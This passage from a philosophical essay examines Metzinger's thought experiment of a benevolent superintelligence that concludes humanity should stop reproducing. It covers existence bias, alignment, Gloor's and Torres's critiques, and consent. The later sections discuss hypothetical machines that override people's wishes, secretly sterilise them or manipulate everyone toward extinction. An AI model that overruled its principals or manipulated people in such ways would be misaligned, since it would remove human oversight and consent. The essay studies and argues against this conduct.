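More generally, suffering dominates if even the square of the function has diminishing returns, and Groff and Ng know of no clear evidence about whether it does. They conclude that evolutionary theory alone should leave us agnostic. They also tried a logarithmic function, which they consider the most plausible. Again, either suffering or enjoyment could predominate, though the balance shifted towards suffering for animals with more intense experiences. In the blog post *How much do wild animals suffer*, Groff (2019) points out that many writings on wild animals had relied on the 1995 result, but adds that the correction does not show that enjoyment predominates.

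In *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, Lukas Gloor (2026) thinks that some people have since drawn too much comfort from the correction. He doubts that suffering becomes milder just because it is common. Most baby sea turtles die, but the survivors live for another 50 to 80 years and need to look after their limbs, so there is no reason to expect the young ones to feel less pain. Hunger cannot fade either, because an animal that got used to it would stop looking for food. An animal with chronic pain can often still reproduce, whereas one in constant bliss would probably neglect its own survival. Gloor concludes that we can learn little from the models either way and should look at the lives of actual animals.

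In *Positive wild animal welfare*, Browning and Veit (2023) challenge the main evidence for the gloomy view and argue that wild animals may often have far better lives than people assume. The Conversation's *What is life like as a wild animal*, a popular version of the argument, suggests that perceiving and exploring the world may be pleasant in itself. If so, Ng's model leaves out a good deal of enjoyment, because it counts only the rewards of reproducing. But this too is a suggestion that needs field research.

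Another difficulty is that, on Metzinger's own theory, only creatures with a conscious model of themselves can suffer. Many of the animals that die young are newly hatched fish and insect larvae, and it is far from clear that they have such a model. If they don't, the number of sufferers is much smaller than the number of deaths. As a precaution, Metzinger would treat any creature with even a rudimentary self-model as able to suffer. That may be a good rule for how to treat animals, but it isn't evidence that they suffer.

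### Why we might be fooling ourselves

Even if people mostly say they feel fairly well, Metzinger can reply that they would say so even if it were untrue. He suspects that an organism that noticed how many of its moments were unpleasant might lose heart and fail to reproduce, so natural selection would favour minds that hide the unpleasantness from themselves. One way is to tell a hopeful life story. When the present is dull or painful, people automatically think about the dissertation they will finish or the children they will raise, and this keeps them going. Metzinger calls this "narrative self-deception" and describes it as a speculative hypothesis.

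According to Metzinger, a deeper bias, existence bias, makes staying alive our default goal in nearly every case of uncertainty. He connects this drive with what the Buddha called *bhava-taṇhā*, the craving for existence. The drive also causes suffering, because people know that they will die and that their strongest wish will fail. Buddhists, however, try to overcome this suffering by letting go of the craving, not by preventing births.

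In a 2009 psychology paper, Scott Eidelman and his colleagues used the term "existence bias" differently, for a tendency to favour whatever already exists, such as a rule or a custom. Metzinger cites the paper but says that his own point goes far beyond such preferences for the status quo. Psychologists can test for Eidelman's bias by telling two groups different things about which option already exists and checking whether their preferences change, but nobody can run that test on the wish to be alive.

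Metzinger draws a possible mechanism from the neuroscientist Karl Friston. In Friston's theory, living things predict that they will go on existing and act to make the prediction come true, mostly by staying in unsurprising states. For example, a person whose body "expects" to be at 37 degrees puts on a coat in the cold. In the Edge essay, Metzinger wonders whether the sense of being a self is a self-fulfilling prophecy of this kind. But the theory would apply equally to a creature with a wonderful life, so while it might explain how we keep ourselves alive, it has no bearing on whether doing so is in our interest. Metzinger seems to accept part of this, since he says that even a precise mathematical model would need a philosophical interpretation.

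Contestabile's "negative welfare hypothesis", that no world has positive total welfare, also depends on existence bias. As Metzinger presents it, people who think that happiness can outweigh suffering misjudge the risks and benefits of life because they want so badly to survive. Metzinger himself also speculates that evolution increases both happiness and suffering, but suffering faster. Groff and Ng's result about more intense experiences fits this, though only weakly.

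The rest of the hypothesis is very hard to test, because we would need to know how someone with no drive to live would weigh happiness and suffering. Severe depression can take away a person's wish to live, but few people would say it gives a clearer view of what life is worth.

### Is wanting to live a mistake?

People can be wrong about how their experiences feel. If a man says he enjoyed his holiday, but his diary shows he was bored on nine days out of ten, we have a reason to correct him. It is harder to say what would show that his wish to go on living is mistaken. If the standard is the balance of happiness and suffering in his life, Metzinger has to show that the balance is negative before he can call the wish a mistake, and existence bias gives him no evidence for that. If the standard is what the man himself wants, his wish to live is some of the best evidence we have about his interests.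 Metzinger rejects independent moral facts, so he cannot easily avoid the second standard.

Tyler Parker (2026) makes a similar objection in *The Premise Metzinger Left Open*, a web essay written with the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Parker says the argument is circular, because calling our preference for existence a "bias" already assumes that existence is not worth having. The essay's own evidence about the value of life comes from two days of conversation with an AI and deserves very little weight.

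The charge of circularity is also a little too strong. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is faulty even in a room that is at 20 degrees. Similarly, if people would want to live no matter how bad their lives were, their wanting to live would not show that their lives are good. Metzinger is right about this, but it only removes one piece of evidence that life is good, without adding any that it is bad. And the desire to live does depend at least somewhat on how bad life is, since some people with painful illnesses refuse treatment that would prolong their lives.

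Existence bias also explains less than Metzinger needs it to. He mostly describes it as a drive to prolong one's own existence, but the machine's conclusion is about beings who do not exist yet. A woman may badly want to go on living and have no wish for children. In *Suffering*, Metzinger widens the claim to protecting "the life process as such", but he goes on to discuss our fear of our own deaths. To explain why people think it is fine to create new lives, he would need a separate bias in favour of having children. There may well be one, since evolution favours reproduction even more directly than survival.

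But if an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit a feeling, it also casts doubt on the urgency of suffering, which is Metzinger's basis for giving suffering priority. Evolution explains that urgency well. An animal that loses a meal may starve, while one that gains an extra meal is only a little better off. Groff and Ng use this to explain why animals should care more about losses than about equal gains, even if suffering and enjoyment take the same resources to produce. So perhaps suffering seems to matter more than joy because creatures who felt that way were more likely to survive.

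Metzinger could answer that nobody has to infer that agony is bad, because it feels bad. That is convincing, but joy feels good in the same way, so this answer does not show that a unit of suffering counts for more than a unit of happiness.

Metzinger's best reply would be that when people's reports about their lives conflict with their reports about individual moments, we should trust the reports about moments. Research on memory gives him some support. *Measuring affect dynamics* (2022) notes that people looking back on an emotional experience give too much weight to its last and most intense moments, and that asking them in real time reduces this bias. But Trampe and colleagues asked people in real time and found more good moments than bad. Metzinger could say that people deceive themselves even about the present moment, as he thinks they do when they call it neutral. But then he could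 no longer rely on his pilot studies, which consist entirely of people's reports about the present moment.

Momentary reports also can't fully settle the question. Kahneman and Riis distinguish between how people feel as they live and how they judge their lives when they think about them. The two are related, but neither is just a poor measurement of the other. A mountaineer might report cold, fear and exhaustion nearly every time she is asked during an expedition, and still be right that it was worth going.

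## Would such a machine be aligned with us, and should we accept its verdict?

Metzinger says his scenario contains no alignment problem, because the machine fully respects our interests and the values we gave it. Yet he also finds it "easy to predict" that humanity would declare war on the machine, and most people would hesitate to call it aligned with humanity in that case.

Both claims could be true, since people sometimes resent those who serve their interests. A doctor who tells an alcoholic to stop drinking may make him furious, but the alcoholic wants to be healthy and may be grateful a year later. Metzinger doesn't expect such a change of mind. He writes that most people could never accept the machine's insight, however good its arguments, so they would never confirm that it had understood them. He thinks war would probably follow even in Scenario 2, where the machine helps people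 make their lives good. Apparently he expects us to resist having our minds rebuilt about as fiercely as we would resist having no descendants.

An early response, Quillette's *Plenty of Room for AI-nxiety* (2018), treated BAAN as the best argument of its kind against building a general AI, on the grounds that even the most moral machine imaginable would put us at "immense risk of non-existence". This assumes that "the most moral machine" describes one definite thing. It might if there were objective moral facts, but Metzinger denies that there are any.

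### What can "correct" mean here?

If moral facts existed independently of what anyone wants, a machine might discover that humanity ought to end. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) points to a passage in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) that comes close to this possibility. If morality required maximising pleasure, the best outcome for the universe might not be the best one for us, and the designers would have to choose between them. Bostrom suggested a compromise: the machine would turn almost everything within reach into pleasure but leave us a small preserve, such as the Milky Way.

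Metzinger's machine cannot have discovered a moral fact. His own example of a sentence with no corresponding moral fact is "One should always minimize the overall amount of suffering in the universe!", which is very close to the machine's conclusion. By his own account, then, that principle is neither true nor false.

The machine can still be right about facts and logic. It may know how often people suffer, what would make them suffer less, and which of their values conflict. But Metzinger also says that it "correctly concludes" that humans cannot act in their own enlightened best interest, and "best interest" sounds like a value judgement. He could define a person's best interest as whatever they would want if they knew all the facts and their values were consistent. The machine's claim would then be about a hypothetical version of that person, and it might be true, but someone would first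 have to specify how to get from the actual person to the hypothetical one.

When two values conflict, consistency requires a person to give up or weaken at least one of them, but it does not determine which. Metzinger writes that the machine looks for an "optimal" way of reconciling our intuitions. He does not say what makes one way better than another, and on his view no moral fact could.

A person who rejected the machine's verdict would be disputing its interpretation of her own values, not defying morality. She can be wrong about those values, but her opinion should carry some weight.

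### What the designers would have to decide

Edge.org lists replies from the environmental scientist Jennifer Jacquet and the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey to the essay. Another reply, Gloor's *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, appeared the same month, August 2017, on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to reduce suffering. Gloor is a fairly sympathetic critic. He finds existence bias a useful concept and sees many reasons to give suffering priority, but he thinks Metzinger neglects people's life goals and what gives their lives meaning.

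Gloor's main objection is that Metzinger has not described the machine fully enough for us to know what it would conclude. Before a machine can "do ethics", its designers have to decide what they mean by ethics, and Gloor doubts that there is one correct answer. People use words like "altruism" loosely and in different ways, so there are many ways to make them precise. Teaching the machine by example does not avoid the problem, because someone still has to pick and label the examples.

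Suppose the designers tell the machine to infer people's wants from their behavior. Economists call wants inferred this way revealed preferences. Every cigarette a man smokes then counts as evidence that he wants to smoke. Gloor says such a machine would never conclude that humans are biased. That is slightly too strong, since someone who picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea must be making some kind of mistake. But the wish to go on living is among the steadiest human wishes, so the machine would record it as a very strong preference and have no reason to call it a bias.

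The designers could instead tell the machine to extrapolate what people would want if they were better informed, more principled and less hypocritical. This machine could find biases, but Gloor points out that there are many ways to resolve the conflicts within one person's mind, and they can lead to different results.

For example, suppose Anna believes two things:

1. It is wrong to expose people to serious suffering without their consent.
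2. It is fine to have a child who will probably have a good life.

Her beliefs conflict, because she also knows that nearly every child will suffer seriously at some point, if only from grief or a last illness, and that no child consents to being born.

One machine follows the rule that general principles override judgements about particular kinds of case, so it keeps the first belief, drops the second, and tells Anna not to have children. Another machine keeps whichever belief Anna is more confident about. She is 80 per cent sure of the first and 95 per cent sure of the second, so this machine keeps the second and adds an exception to the first for suffering that is an unavoidable part of a life that will probably be good. It tells her she may have children.

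Both machines have the same facts, start from Anna's own values and make no logical error. Both rules are also respectable. People follow the first when they let a principle of equal treatment overrule their prejudices about foreigners, and the second when they reject a clever theory because it implies something monstrous. More intelligence would help a machine apply either rule, but would not show which rule to use.

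Metzinger's machine seems to use something like the first rule. It turns our intuition about the urgency of suffering into a general priority and puts that priority above our belief that most lives are worth starting. Metzinger could object that Anna's 95 per cent is a product of evolution, so the second rule gives weight to her biases, but her 80 per cent is a product of evolution too.

### Leave the machine free, or rule the verdict out?

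Gloor thinks people might accept the machine's verdict if it could persuade them, through honest argument, that it had understood what they care about on reflection. Metzinger predicts the hard case, in which the machine cannot persuade them. People would then have to decide whether to trust the procedure they had given the machine or their own conviction that the result was unacceptable.

Gloor sees a danger both in letting the machine's moral inquiry run freely and in vetoing a BAAN-like outcome in advance. People have had serious moral blind spots and probably still do, which is a reason to let the inquiry run freely. But without moral facts to guide it, the inquiry could reach conclusions that have nothing to do with what anyone now means by ethics. A veto would turn our preference for existence over the avoidance of suffering into an axiom, so nothing could ever show it to be a bias.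 Gloor does not choose between the two, and says the skill lies in giving the machine the right amount of guidance.

A machine can reach a conclusion without acting on it. OpenAI takes roughly this approach in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, asks models to understand human values while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the Spec warning that a model undermines human agency if it decides for itself, without telling anyone, what people truly want or which future society should choose.

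If Metzinger's machine worked like this, it could publish its case against having children and people could ignore it, so there would be little reason for a war. If it acted anyway, it would be overriding the people it was supposed to serve, and it would be odd to still call it aligned with them. People can agree in advance to being overruled, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders. But in Metzinger's story they only recognise the machine as a moral authority, which does not give it permission to overrule them.

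If the machine is right and we are biased, leaving the decision to people lets our bias determine the outcome, and beings who had no say in it will suffer as a result.

Gloor himself would rather look for a future that people with very different values could support. He gives three criteria:

1. The vision is cooperative, with support as broad as possible.
2. It contains comparatively little suffering.
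3. The plans for reaching it have safeguards against catastrophic failure.

Gloor thinks the first criterion most probably rules out universal anti-natalism, because so many people would oppose it. Scenario 2 could meet that criterion if its future were rich and uncontroversial enough for people of many different outlooks to see it as mostly utopian. Gloor deliberately included the word "comparatively" in the second criterion. Some people's idea of a good life includes rock climbing, with its moments of fear and aching muscles, and he thinks it would be very uncooperative to object to that when the alternatives include futures with astronomical amounts of suffering. He also suspects that people who care most about suffering may achieve the most through the third criterion, because a plan for utopia that goes slightly wrong could be much worse than no plan.

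Broad support is a poor test of whether the machine is right, since unpopular moral views have sometimes been correct. Gloor instead appeals to broad support because aligning a superintelligence is already hard, and he thinks that groups competing to impose their own values would make it harder. An anti-natalist who accepted this could believe the machine was right and still oppose building it.

### Does it matter how humanity ends?

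In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) imagines a superintelligence that, contrary to Metzinger's prediction, persuades everyone. It uses a "superpower" of social manipulation to convince the whole world of Benatar's asymmetry, and so that being born is always a harm. People stop having children, and humanity dies out over 120 years. Torres considers this unlikely but not impossible, and notes that it shares some themes with BAAN.

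Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, much as one might separate dying from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that the process is bad if it makes people suffer or cuts their lives short. The disagreement is about the state that follows:

| View | Is the absence of humans itself bad? | If a machine persuades everyone to stop having children | If a machine kills everyone violently |
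|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | No, only the process can be bad | Not bad | Very bad |
| Further-loss | Yes, because of everything that is lost | Still very bad | Very bad, and much of the badness may lie in the loss |
| Pro-extinctionist | No, it is better than our continued existence | Very good, for most who hold the view | Very bad while it happens, then an improvement |

These are broad groups, and not everyone in them would agree with the verdicts. Torres mostly favours the equivalence view, according to which there is nothing bad about people freely deciding not to have children, even if everyone does so. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. Roughly, an act is wrong on that theory if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. If extinction had no involuntary bad effects on living people, none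 of them could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it.

But 120 years of decline might be unpleasant. Torres argues that a catastrophe that caused extinction would bring extra despair, because nobody could comfort anyone by saying it was not the end of the world. The same could be true of a slow and voluntary ending, which would also leave very old people with no young people to look after them. Torres reports that Benatar has suggested that creating some new people might be justified to spare the final generation, a plan he calls "phased extinction". That position is softer than his comparison of such births to a Ponzi scheme.

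On further-loss views, even painless, voluntary extinction would be a disaster. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes", though he saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy. Carl Sagan calculated that extinction could prevent 500 trillion future lives, assuming humanity would otherwise last another 10 million years at a constant population, with lives of 100 years.

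This objection to BAAN depends on those future lives being good. If the negative-balance premise is true, then by the same calculation the prospect of 500 trillion future people is a reason to stop having children. If we die out, nobody will finish our science, sing our songs or remember the dead, and these are losses whatever the balance of happiness and suffering. But anyone who opposes the machine on these grounds alone has to say that preventing such losses can justify creating people whose lives are bad for them, which is hard to accept.

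Some further-loss theorists also define humanity very broadly. Bostrom has defined it as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include the machine. On that definition, humanity would survive BAAN for as long as the machine kept running, though I doubt this would comfort many people.

Pro-extinctionists welcome human extinction but usually care a great deal about how it happens. Benatar thinks "it would be better, all things considered, if there were no more people" (quoted by Mogensen in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*). Yet he accepts only what he calls dying-extinction, in which people stop having children, and rejects killing-extinction. The nineteenth-century pessimist Eduard von Hartmann left the method open. He thought that people knew too little to choose one and should keep developing science until they found a way to end all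 life in the universe. Metzinger's machine is close to the means he hoped science would find.

Torres describes killing-extinction as roughly involuntary and dying-extinction as voluntary, but a machine that secretly made everyone infertile would cause an involuntary extinction without killing anyone. Benatar would object, since he opposes coercion. It is harder to object on an equivalence view that counts only suffering and early death. Many people would grieve for the children they could not have, but if the machine also relieved their grief, nothing it had done would be bad on that view. Explaining what is wrong here requires adding that people are entitled to make such a decision themselves.

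### When would agreement count as consent?

Torres's machine is skilled at manipulation, but on the equivalence view Torres finds that it does nothing wrong only if it persuades people "through genuinely good philosophical arguments". The people it persuades might not be able to tell such arguments from manipulation. Lies and threats would clearly make their agreement worthless, but a machine that understands every human bias would hardly need them. It could manipulate people by choosing which true things to tell them and when, for example by raising the subject with new parents when they are exhausted.

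People can consent to some things they do not fully understand, as patients do when they agree to operations without knowing much medicine. But patients can ask a second doctor, and the first one is not vastly better than they are at reasoning and persuasion. Mathematicians accept some proofs too long for anyone to read, because a simple program can check each step. People could check parts of the machine's case in this way, but no program can verify how much weight suffering deserves.

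A better test is whether the machine could have persuaded the same people of the opposite. If it could just as easily have talked them into having more children, their agreement shows little beyond how persuasive it is. One could test this by having a second, equally capable machine argue the other side. If people kept siding with whichever machine spoke last, their agreement would not count as consent.

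Another approach is to keep the gap in ability from growing so large. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits would make the machine's arguments easier to check, but they might also rule out the superior moral insight that Metzinger's story is about.

The amount of agreement the machine would need is a reason for suspicion. Torres points out that extinction would not require everyone to stop having children, because a population can become too small to sustain itself. Estimates of the smallest sustainable population range from 150 to 40,000 people. But if the machine persuaded 99.99 per cent of 8 billion people, 800,000 would remain unpersuaded, twenty times the highest estimate. They might well go on having children, many of whom would probably share their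 parents' views. So peaceful extinction would require almost everyone to agree, for decades, on a question that deeply divides people. No human argument has ever produced that much agreement, and if a machine's argument did, I would suspect manipulation before concluding that the argument was sound.
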